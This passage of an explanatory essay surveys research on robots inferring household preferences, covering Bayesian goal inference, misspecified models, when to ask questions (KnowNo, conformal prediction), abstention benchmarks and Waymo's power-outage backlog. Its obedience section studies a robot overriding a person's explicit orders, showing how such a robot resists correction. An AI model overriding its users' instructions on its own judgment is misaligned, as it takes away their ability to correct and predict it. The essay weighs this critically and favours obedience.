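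Now suppose that eight clean plates are on the sideboard. She is probably expecting guests, so before she speaks the three preferences have probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The same three words change these to 36, 55 and 9 per cent. The tray now averages 8.7 points and leaving the jigsaw 6.2, so the robot uses the tray. This required no rule about plates on sideboards, but the robot did need a source for the new starting probabilities.

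A language model can estimate how likely a person with a given goal is to say something. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to play a person with a particular goal, then measure the probability it assigns to the user's actual words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from somebody who wants cocoa than from somebody who wants noodles. They tested this in a text-based grocery shop and a simulated home, but language models also played the users, and another language model may have found it easier to predict these simulated users' remarks than those of real people.

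The robot can also use the person's actions as evidence, by multiplying the probability of each preference by the chance that somebody with that preference would act that way. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two kinds of evidence while a robot plans. In their example, somebody asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The request fits both pasta and rice, but the robot considers pasta more likely and fetches some. When the person adds it to the pot, the robot becomes more confident that they want pasta. Neither the request nor the boiling water indicates which sauce the person wants, so the robot asks.

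### When inferring beats obeying

A robot that infers what people want may do something other than what they told it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is an improvement. In the paper's model, the value of an action to a person is a weighted sum of the action's features, as in many reward functions, and only she knows the weights. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else.

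The person sometimes gives the wrong order. Their orders follow the usual model of noisy choices, except that a larger β means more mistakes instead of fewer. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it gains compared with following every order.

Suppose a woman tells a robot every evening either to wash her wine glass by hand or to put it in the dishwasher. She always prefers the same one, but she names it only 80 per cent of the time. If the robot starts with even odds, every order to wash by hand multiplies the odds in favour of hand-washing by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every order to use the dishwasher divides them by 4. If she orders hand-washing on the first four evenings and the dishwasher on the fifth, the odds are then 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent, so a robot that infers her preference washes the glass by hand against her order. In the long run it will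 almost always treat the glass as she prefers, while an obedient robot will do so only 80 per cent of the time.

If she names the right treatment only 60 per cent of the time, the robot has more to gain from inferring what she wants, because an obedient one is wrong on 40 per cent of evenings. But her orders are also weaker evidence, so the same five orders now give odds of only about 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent. Milli and colleagues also found in their simulations that when the person is more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage is greater but takes longer to reach.

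If a robot has a correct model of the person and chooses the action with the highest expected value, it provably never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. It can always follow the order, and it departs from the order only when it expects another action to be better. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. As the first robot learns what the person wants, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for that person.

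### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

These results change if the robot's model leaves out a feature the woman cares about. Suppose her orders contained no mistakes. On the first four evenings she used a crystal glass, which has to be washed by hand, and on the fifth she used a cheap one. The robot's description of the scene records both as "glass", so it has the same evidence as before, reaches the same 98 per cent, and overrides a sensible order.

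In Milli and colleagues' simulations, with ten possible actions and usually ten features, a robot whose model was missing features obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but its advantage over the order-following robot still grew towards the maximum as it learned. An engineer who is unsure whether the kind of glass matters should therefore include it in the model.

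The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates her preferences. One method picks the weights that make her past orders most probable, without a prior. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this method will follow her first order as long as some possible set of weights would make that order the best one. The robot also acts the same whatever β it assumes, because changing β rescales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the best action unchanged. A robot that averages over all the possible weights, which is the best method if its model is correct, has neither guarantee.

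The first guarantee provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether they lead to the same order. They should nearly every time. If they often don't, the robot's model is probably missing something, so the robot continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

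Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but engineers should make them err on the side of obedience for now. All their evidence comes from proofs and simulations in which each round is independent of the last. They also assume that the person's preferences stay fixed, so a robot may treat the person's change of mind as a mistake.

### The case for doing as told

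In this model, only the result of the task matters. But people also need to be able to predict and correct what a robot does. If a literal robot puts the wrong glass in the dishwasher, the woman can see that her order was wrong and give a better one. If the robot washes the glass by hand after she told it to use the dishwasher, she can't easily tell whether it misheard, malfunctioned or decided that she had made a mistake.

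Correcting it may also be difficult. Suppose she really has changed her mind about the glass after four orders for hand-washing. After her first order for the dishwasher, the robot still puts the odds at 64 to 1 against her meaning it. Repeating the order lowers them to 16 to 1, then 4 to 1, and the fourth order makes them even. She has to give the order five times before the odds favor her meaning it, whereas an obedient robot would have used the dishwasher the first time.

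Some people also mean exactly what they say. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models with two speakers, one who relied on the listener to fill in gaps from context and one who meant only the literal words. With the first speaker, GPT chose the contextual reading of an incomplete instruction in 98 per cent of cases, Claude in 92.4 per cent and Gemini in 88.8 per cent. With the second speaker, even when feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, GPT still chose it in 79 per cent of cases, Gemini in 70 per cent and Claude in the same 92.4 per cent. People had similar difficulty in an earlier experiment, where some kept to the contextual reading with less confidence and others began to vary their guesses. A literal speaker may therefore have trouble getting such a system to interpret her instructions literally.

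Obedience isn't always safer, though. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. More importantly, a robot can obey an order only as far as the order specifies what to do. Every order in their model specifies one action, but "clear the table" leaves thousands of plans open, and a robot has to choose one even if it never tries to infer what the person wants.

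One compromise is to follow the explicit words and use inference only for what they leave open. A robot told "clear the table, but leave the jigsaw" would then leave the jigsaw even if it inferred with high confidence that she would prefer the tray. This gives up some of the advantage that Milli and colleagues describe, because the robot would also follow her mistaken instructions, but she could reliably overrule its guesses.

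### Learning a household's rules from examples

General knowledge about what people want does not cover everything in a particular home. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot that learns from a handful of examples where one person keeps things. For instance, the person types that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple shirts and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises this as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. The robot can then put away a beige shirt or navy socks, which the person never mentioned. It can learn in the same way which things to set down carefully and which to toss.

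The summary also makes it easier to recognise objects. The robot drives to the nearest thing on the floor, photographs it and uses an image classifier to decide which of the rule's categories it belongs to. The classifier only has to tell light clothes from dark ones, not identify every kind of garment.

Wu and colleagues tested the language part on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. For each place, the model was given two examples and had to sort two new objects. The model, a version of the now very old GPT-3, chose the right place for 91.2 per cent of the new objects on average. The real robot correctly put away 85.0 per cent of objects in its test rooms. These are good results for so few examples, but the person had chosen examples that covered every place and had told the robot what they were examples of. The classifier also has to assign each object to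 one of the categories in the rule, so the robot would put a hearing aid it found on the floor wherever the most similar category goes.

*Inferring the Unspoken*, from the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, removes some of this help. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 290 preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. Of these, 75 concern how to perform an action (such as how full to fill a cup), 135 where things go or how to handle them, and 80 the order of tasks. The main experiments used the last two groups.

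Each of the benchmark's 5,000 test groups contains three demonstrations, a new scene and an under-specified instruction. The demonstrations are recordings of an agent doing several tasks, and may follow several rules at once. The rule that the new instruction calls for is not labeled. In one case, the demonstrations show the agent putting oranges, apples, a banana and a strawberry on a bed, and a DVD and a pen on a table. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Only the fruit should go on the bed, but Llama 3, an older model, put all three objects on it.

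Xu and colleagues divide the problem into two steps, where D is the set of demonstrations and A is a plan:

1. Find the most likely preference: θ̂ = argmax P(θ | D, w, x).
2. Find the best plan for that preference: Â = argmax P(A | w, θ̂, x).

Their method has the model write down the preference, such as "wash fruit before eating", before it plans. To find out which step goes wrong, they compared three conditions. In the first, the model planned directly from the demonstrations. In the second, it stated the preference it had inferred and planned from that. In the third, they told it the right preference. They measured error by counting how many steps someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The correct plans averaged 15.80 steps for placement rules and 35.87 for ordering rules.

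| Model and rule | Planned directly | Stated the preference first | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, ordering | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordering | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

GPT-5.5 received exact written records of the scenes and actions, while Gemini had to work from video frames.

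For placement rules, GPT-5.5 planned almost perfectly when given the preference, so nearly all of its error came from failing to infer or use the preference. For ordering rules, its error was still near 10, more than a quarter of the average plan's length, even when given the preference, so planning a long sequence of tasks was difficult in itself.

Having GPT-5.5 state the preference before planning removed about 62 per cent of the error it could have avoided by knowing the placement rule, and 78 per cent for ordering rules. Part of this gain probably came from simply mentioning preferences, which the prompt for direct planning didn't do. When Xu and colleagues asked models to work out the preference but output only the plan, the models already did considerably better, and writing the preference down added a smaller improvement. Stating the preference made almost no difference to EILEV,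 a model designed to learn from this kind of video, whose placement error was 12.88 without the statement and 12.89 with it.

The benchmark also measured how often a model named the right preference, with and without the demonstrations:

| Model and rule | With three demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 92.48% | 82.01% |
| GPT-5.5, ordering | 78.01% | 18.71% |
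| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 63.28% | 31.92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordering | 52.10% | 14.28% |

GPT-5.5 could name most placement rules without seeing anything the person had done, which suggests that many of the rules were conventional. Its high placement score is therefore weak evidence that it would learn the habits of an unusual household. The ordering rules are a better test, because general knowledge helped very little with them. Gemini's lower scores suggest that a robot working from its own camera would do worse than one with perfect records. Gemini also lost more accuracy when the room changed. On ordering rules, its accuracy fell from 68.21 per cent when the demonstrations and the test shared a room to 52.10 per cent when they didn't, while GPT-5.5's fell from 86.90 to 78.01 per cent.

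Software, not real people, chose a preference from the list and generated demonstrations of it, so the demonstrations contained no mistakes or changes of preference. Xu and colleagues also note that they gave the models relevant demonstrations, whereas a robot in a home would have to find them among everything it had seen. Their measure counts steps and does not account for harm.

### Reading the state of a room

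A robot new to a home has seen no demonstrations, but the state of the home is evidence of what the people who live there want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room people have been using is already arranged largely to suit them. If a fragile vase in the middle of a room is still intact, people have probably been walking around it on purpose.

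Their method, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, asks how likely the present state s₀ would be if people had wanted θ:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(ξ | θ), summed over every past course of events ξ that ends in s₀.

It then applies Bayes' rule, with s₀ as the evidence. If people didn't care about the vase, many of the possible pasts would have ended with it broken, so an intact vase is evidence that they do care. The method can't learn about a preference that would leave no trace. If walking on a carpet doesn't mark it, the room looks the same whether or not people avoid it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which a carpet is still pristine although it offers a route across the room. The robot can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet and that it should avoid it too.

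Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains that if people have already arranged a room as they like it, most changes will make it worse, so doing nothing is often a good default. This default doesn't always work, because people also leave things in states they don't want, such as dirty plates on a table. The robot has to know enough about meals to recognise that the plates are left over from eating and weren't deliberately arranged that way.

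The jigsaw is easier to interpret. Hundreds of pieces have been fitted together or sorted by colour, so somebody has spent hours on it and wanted it undisturbed while they worked. The state of the table doesn't show whether they still want that. Apart from the dust, a jigsaw that somebody left yesterday looks much like one that the family abandoned a month ago.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small environments designed to illustrate it, where it inferred both side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised. However, it had to consider every past that could have led to the present state, which is possible only in very simple worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues instead trained neural networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably produced it. In simulations of moving bodies, their program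 learned to reproduce a specific skill from a single state, which is a much simpler task than working out a family's history from its dining table.

### When the right preference is missing

In the worked example, the robot considered three preferences. Suppose the woman cares about noise because a baby is asleep next door, and none of the three is about noise. When the robot starts stacking plates, she tells it to put them down. All three preferences involve taking the plates to the kitchen, so none of them makes this order likely. But Bayes' rule divides by the total, so the three probabilities still add up to 100 per cent, however badly the preferences fit her order.

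*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks how well its best explanation of a person's behaviour fits. The robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table and considers three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It estimates the weights θ on these features together with β, which here measures how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights. If some weights explain a demonstration well, the robot assigns a high probability to those weights combined with a high β. If none do, it spreads the probability over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can take this as a sign that it lacks the right feature.

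For example, one simulated demonstration keeps the cup away from the person's body, which the robot has no feature for. The robot ends up unsure about every explanation, as it should. In another example, somebody guides the arm by hand to keep the cup near the table. The movement is imperfect, but the robot still finds the right weights, with a somewhat lower β. Twelve people also gave demonstrations. When they avoided the laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, it again found the right weights.

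The check also helps when people push the arm to correct it. In one example, the robot's only feature is closeness to the table, and a person pushes its arm to keep a mug upright. Without the check, the robot interprets every push as a preference about distance from the table, so it keeps changing its path and the arm swings up and down. With the check, it learns much less from the pushes and moves smoothly. This prevents it from learning a false preference, but it still doesn't learn that the mug should stay upright.

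Ma and colleagues use a similar check for conversation. Their program adds an "unspecified" goal to the specific ones, and the language model represents it by playing a person with no stated goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing" and the only other candidates are cocoa and noodles, the unspecified goal fits the words best. The program then asks a language model to propose new goals. This can add preferences that no engineer listed, but only if the user's words fit the existing ones badly. "Clear the table" fits all three of the earlier preferences fairly well, so this check would not lead the robot to consider the baby until the user objected.

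Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method. A robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong preference and mistake whatever doesn't fit for ordinary clumsiness. This will happen more often the more preferences the robot can represent, and it may need a lot of varied input to rule them all out.

### Options that the person didn't have

Even if the robot's list of possible preferences includes the right one, the robot can misjudge which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a man buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive, flashy packet and a cheaper, plainer one that contains more peanuts. The man notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

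The error arises in the usual model of noisy choices. The robot calculates the probability of a choice by dividing exp(β·r) for that option by the sum of exp(β·r) over every option it thinks the person had, where r is an option's reward and a higher β means fewer mistakes. An option the person never had adds to the sum, so her actual choice looks like a rejection of it.

Suppose a woman boxes her jigsaw whenever guests are coming, because she has to clear the table and doesn't know that there is a tray in the cupboard. She knows of only one option, so her choice isn't evidence of whether she minds breaking up the jigsaw. The robot knows about the tray and assumes that she does too. It considers two possibilities. Either she doesn't care whether the jigsaw stays whole, or she does and the tray is worth 1 point more to her than the box. With β = 1, it expects her to use the box half the time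 if she doesn't care and 27 per cent of the time if she does. If it starts with even odds, its probability that she cares falls to 35 per cent after one evening and 4 per cent after five. It then starts boxing the jigsaw for her, although she would have been glad to learn about the tray.

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from such mistakes in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava, comparing how well it did with the right and the wrong idea of the person's options. The median loss was zero for each of the five kinds of mistake they studied, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its route. The results were worst when the person lacked the best option and her real options and the ones the robot assumed each included something the other didn't. The average loss was then 2.06, and in one case it was 24.7. In an example of this kind,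 the person had two bad routes and showed the robot the one with slightly less lava. Her route was longer and had more lava than any other the robot thought she could have shown, so it concluded that she liked long routes and lava.

They suggest having the robot assume a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. This doesn't prevent the mistake about the tray, where the robot's set already includes everything the woman could do, plus a better option that she didn't have. In the grids, mistakes of that kind caused an average loss of 0.23. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) instead has the robot estimate which options the person had and, if anything, underestimate them. In one of its simulations, the person steers towards a goal and wants to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance ahead. If her route runs into lava that she couldn't see, a robot that allows for her limited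 view need not conclude that she chose it.

A person giving an instruction also chooses her words from a set of options. The calculation for "clear the table" made it less likely that the woman wanted the jigsaw boxed, because she could have said so. That inference is reasonable if she knows the jigsaw is there. But if she calls from the hall and hasn't seen the hearing aid her guest left on the table, she couldn't have mentioned it. A robot that assumes she has seen everything on the table will take her silence as a sign that nothing there needs special care.

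## When the robot should ask, act or hold back

A robot that isn't sure whether the woman in the hall has seen her guest's hearing aid can ask her. But if it also asks about the jigsaw, the glass, the laptop and the medicine, answering could take her as much effort as clearing the table herself. The robot needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

A simple rule compares the expected loss from acting on the robot's best guess with the cost of asking. Let p be the robot's confidence in its best guess, L the loss if that guess is wrong, and c the cost of a question. The robot should ask if

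(1 − p)·L > c.

Suppose a robot loses 10 points for a wrong action and 1 point for asking a question. At 70 per cent confidence, it would lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average by acting, so it should ask. At 95 per cent, it would lose only 0.5 points on average, so it should act. The break-even point is 90 per cent. If a mistake with a jigsaw loses 100 points, the break-even point for the jigsaw rises to 99 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent confident should then ask about the jigsaw, but not about a plate if a mistake with the plate loses only 10 points.

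This assumes that the person always answers correctly. If she is wrong one time in twenty, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 points, and the break-even point falls to 85 per cent.

A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. In the earlier calculation for "clear the table", the robot was 69 per cent sure that the woman wanted the jigsaw left alone. If she wanted either of the other two outcomes, leaving it scored 6 points less than the best action. Acting on the best guess therefore loses about 0.31 × 6 = 1.9 points on average, so a question that lowers the score by 1 point is worthwhile. But she wants the dishes gone in all three cases, so the robot has no reason to ask about them and can carry them out while it waits for her answer.

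The rule works only if the robot's confidence is *calibrated*, which means that when the robot is 95 per cent confident, it is right 95 per cent of the time. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time at that confidence, it will still act, because it calculates an average loss of half a point when the true average is 3. Over a hundred such decisions, it will lose about 300 points, whereas it would have lost 100 by asking each time.

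The robot also needs a value for the harm an error would do. At 95 per cent confidence, the robot should act under this rule if that harm is below 20 points and ask if it is above. An engineer who can't say whether a broken jigsaw counts as 10 points of harm or 60 therefore can't say whether the robot should act or ask. This is the same number that was hard to choose when writing a penalty.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

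Language models can be very confident and wrong, so a robot can't simply use their probabilities in the rule. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present a system called KnowNo that corrects for this using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a guaranteed error rate. It works as follows:

1. Engineers collect a calibration set of situations like those the robot will meet, and somebody marks the right action in each. The experiments used 400.
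2. For each situation, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter. Scoring letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which are less probable simply because they contain more words.
4. For each calibration situation, the program calculates κ = 1 − (the score of the right option). It sorts these values and picks a threshold q̂, the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. N is the number of situations and ε is the error rate that the user will accept.
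5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, it carries that one out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, and she stops the robot if the right option isn't there.

With 400 situations and an accepted error rate of 15 per cent, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest value. If this value is 0.8, the robot keeps options that score at least 0.2. If leaving the jigsaw scores 0.55, the tray scores 0.30 and nothing else scores above 0.1, two options remain and the robot asks about them.

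If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400, the guarantee holds because its κ is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85 per cent. When it is, the set contains the right option. This figure averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They have only one, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, which gives a 99 per cent chance that their calibration set delivers the promised rate.

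This argument holds even if the language model's scores are poor. Poor scores raise the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help in 67 per cent of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E.

In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. Each sequence's score is the lowest score that the right action received at any step, and a single threshold applies to the entire task.

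In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but its instructions described only some of them. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, KnowNo planned correctly in 76 per cent of 50 trials and finished the task in 74 per cent, while a version that never asked for help finished it in 38 per cent. But KnowNo asked for help at 58 per cent of the steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of the trials. The figures are dated, since the experiment used PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, but they illustrate that guaranteeing a success rate can require a lot of questions.

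### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect this set in the user's home. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks, which is a lot to ask of a family. Examples from October would also be a poor guide to Christmas, when the house has guests, candles and a visiting dog, and the robot would have no warning that the guarantee no longer held.

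The error rate is also an average over all situations. If one situation in ten involves a jigsaw, the robot could get every jigsaw wrong, make mistakes in about 5.5 per cent of other cases, and still meet a target of 85 per cent. KnowNo treats all errors alike, whereas the ask-or-act rule gives serious errors more weight.

Ren and colleagues also require that the person answer truthfully, that the text describing the scene include everything relevant, and that the robot be able to carry out the chosen action. If the robot's camera software misses the hearing aid, the language model's input won't mention it, so the robot won't ask about it.

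Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) observes that poor scores produce sets of options too large to be informative, so the robot asks too much. It has a vision-language model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each intention, and then judge how likely each action is under each intention. When conformal prediction was applied to the combined scores, the sets still included the right option at a high rate, and the robot asked for help less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the language model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options, and reports that the robot needs help substantially less often.

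*CoFineLLM* assumes a known environment, so asking fewer questions doesn't make the guarantee more reliable in an unfamiliar house. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that *exchangeability*, the assumption that a new case could swap places with any calibration case without affecting the probabilities, is less plausible when an agent makes a series of decisions. Calibrating on whole sequences accounts for the dependence between steps, but new sequences still have to resemble those in the calibration set.

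### Whether models notice that they should not answer

A robot can ask a useful question only if it notices that something is missing. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with questions about homes. The researchers first showed videos of indoor scenes to 50 people without special training and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot. Of these, 32.4 per cent lacked context the robot would need.

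The AbstainEQA benchmark has 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and 1,636 that it can answer. The main measure was *abstention recall*, the percentage of unanswerable questions that a model declined. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 300 (a correlation of 0.88).

| Why the robot should decline | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
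|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several things fit the description | What is on the white cabinet? | 3.66% | 4.40% | 88.55% |
| The answer depends on taste | Is the painting on the wall beautiful? | 13.37% | 15.12% | 75.23% |
| The question assumes something false | What material is the teddy bear on the bed? (There is no bear.) | 13.24% | 39.71% | 94.19% |
| The robot would have to open or move something | What is inside the box? | 25.07% | 60.90% | 98.74% |
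| The video doesn't contain the information | Who put the vase on the table? | 51.90% | 86.30% | 99.10% |
| All unanswerable questions | | 22.19% | 42.79% | 91.17% |

Of the six models tested, Gemini had the best overall result and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the worst, at 1.04 per cent. The models did best when the information was plainly absent and very badly when several things fitted the description, the case most like an under-specified command. The software agents in AM-BENCH likewise went ahead and finished their tasks when constraints were missing.

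Telling a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that it may decline made it more reluctant to answer any question, but hardly changed its overall accuracy in telling questions it should answer from those it should decline. The share of unanswerable questions that it declined rose from 28.61 to 75.86 per cent, while the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.85 to 56.84 per cent.

Training on examples raised recall to 83.27 per cent, but Wu and colleagues got the same figure with random images in place of the real ones. The model had learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions. "What is on the white cabinet?" can be answered in a room with one white cabinet, so a robot has to look at the room to judge whether the question is answerable.

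All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark is strict, since a helpful robot might describe what is on each white cabinet instead of declining. It tests answers, not actions, so it doesn't measure how often a model would move the wrong thing.

### Choosing what to ask about

A robot that has noticed it doesn't know enough still has to find the right question to ask. Two papers from the same group at MIT address this problem for robots that learn a reward function from demonstrations. Suppose, for example, that someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. She always keeps the mug upright but passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think about it.

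In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the variation between demonstrations to infer which features people neglected. Features that people attend to, such as the mug's tilt, should vary little. The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which somebody either did or didn't attend to it, and picks the set of neglected features that fits best. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. For the neglected feature, it gives the new demonstrations much more weight than the original ones.

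In simulation, the arm began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. This method generally recovered the right reward faster than asking about features at random. One exception was height above the table, where demonstrations that ignored it could still turn out well.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot named the feature it was unsure about, showed them what it would currently do, or just asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, naming the feature improved the result by 0.021, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.016 and 0.018. The differences were no longer significant when Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve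 preferred it.

Giving a demonstration is hard work, especially for somebody who has already struggled to give a good one, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better. If the original demonstrations led the robot to infer wrongly that the laptop doesn't matter, the usual way of choosing such questions uses up the early ones on correcting that mistake. In the new method, the robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, starts afresh on those she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones count for almost nothing. It then picks the two movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. These will normally differ in a neglected feature.

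Across 20 simulated set-ups, this approach beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent after four questions, came when the robot was carrying a utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

Twelve people also took part in this study. The corrected starting point and an explanation of what to look for each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. People found the questions easier with an explanation, but their rankings of the methods showed no significant preference. They reported much less physical effort than a different group of twelve who had given demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 on a workload scale), but the difference in total workload wasn't significant.

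Explanations had a drawback in the simulations. If the robot tells somebody to consider only the distance to the laptop, it can't learn from her answer how she would trade that distance against anything else. With one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. A robot that asks the woman to think only about her jigsaw will learn that she wants it whole, which it could have guessed, but not whether she would leave the table cluttered to keep it that way.

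In both user studies, Merker and colleagues told the participants what mattered and gave the robot the correct neglected feature, so the studies tested communication and learning but not the robot's ability to identify that feature. The robot also can't ask about a feature missing from its list, such as a guest's hearing aid.

### Turning answers into rules

A robot that asks the same question every evening will soon annoy its household. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which converts a short conversation into a list of written rules. CLIPR starts with about ten sample requests, each with several acceptable responses, but no information about which response the user prefers. A language model identifies attributes on which the responses differ, such as the temperature of a drink, and asks the user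 about any that the conversation hasn't covered. When the model determines that it has enough information, or runs out of questions, it writes the rules.

In one conversation, a participant asked for cold drinks and no caffeine after 2 p.m. The resulting rules included "Always serve drinks cold" and one against caffeine after lunch. Under the second rule, the robot would refuse her a coffee at 1:30 p.m., but she could see the mistake in the list and correct it. That would be much harder with numerical weights.

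CLIPR also monitors how often the user accepts its choices. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, it may ask another question and propose a revised rule. It adopts the new rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household choices, using a language model to simulate a user with a fixed list of preferences. CLIPR chose the preferred option in 83.3 per cent of kitchen tasks, 67.1 per cent of requests to fetch something and 47.8 per cent of decisions about where to put things. Without any information about preferences, the same models scored 50.3, 30.8 and 28.0 per cent. TidyBot's method, which summarises examples without asking questions, scored 75.3, 31.0 and 35.5 per cent.

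In a study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 each answered up to five questions. In situations that resembled the examples, CLIPR then chose correctly 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for GATE, which asks similar questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules. In unfamiliar situations the two were close, at 87.3 and 85.3 per cent, so written rules had a clear advantage only in familiar ones.

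Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable and that the user accepts or rejects every decision. If a family changes its mind, for example by getting bored with jigsaws, CLIPR's check on revisions might reject a rule that suits the family now, because that rule would do badly on the decisions the family judged in November.

### When every robot asks at once

How long a robot waits for an answer depends partly on how many others are asking. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an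 answer that they added to the congestion.

Videos on social media showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

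Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 40 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they answer 80 a minute. With 60 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. With 120, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After half an hour it contains 1,200 cars, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. A rule that sets the penalty for asking at 1 point, based on ordinary days, would by then set it far too low.

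If each car took the queue into account, it would ask less but also cross junctions with less confidence. Sharing answers is safer. All the cars were uncertain for the same reason, so one message that the power was out across a district could have answered many of their questions. Waymo has taken roughly this approach, sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross "more decisively". Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

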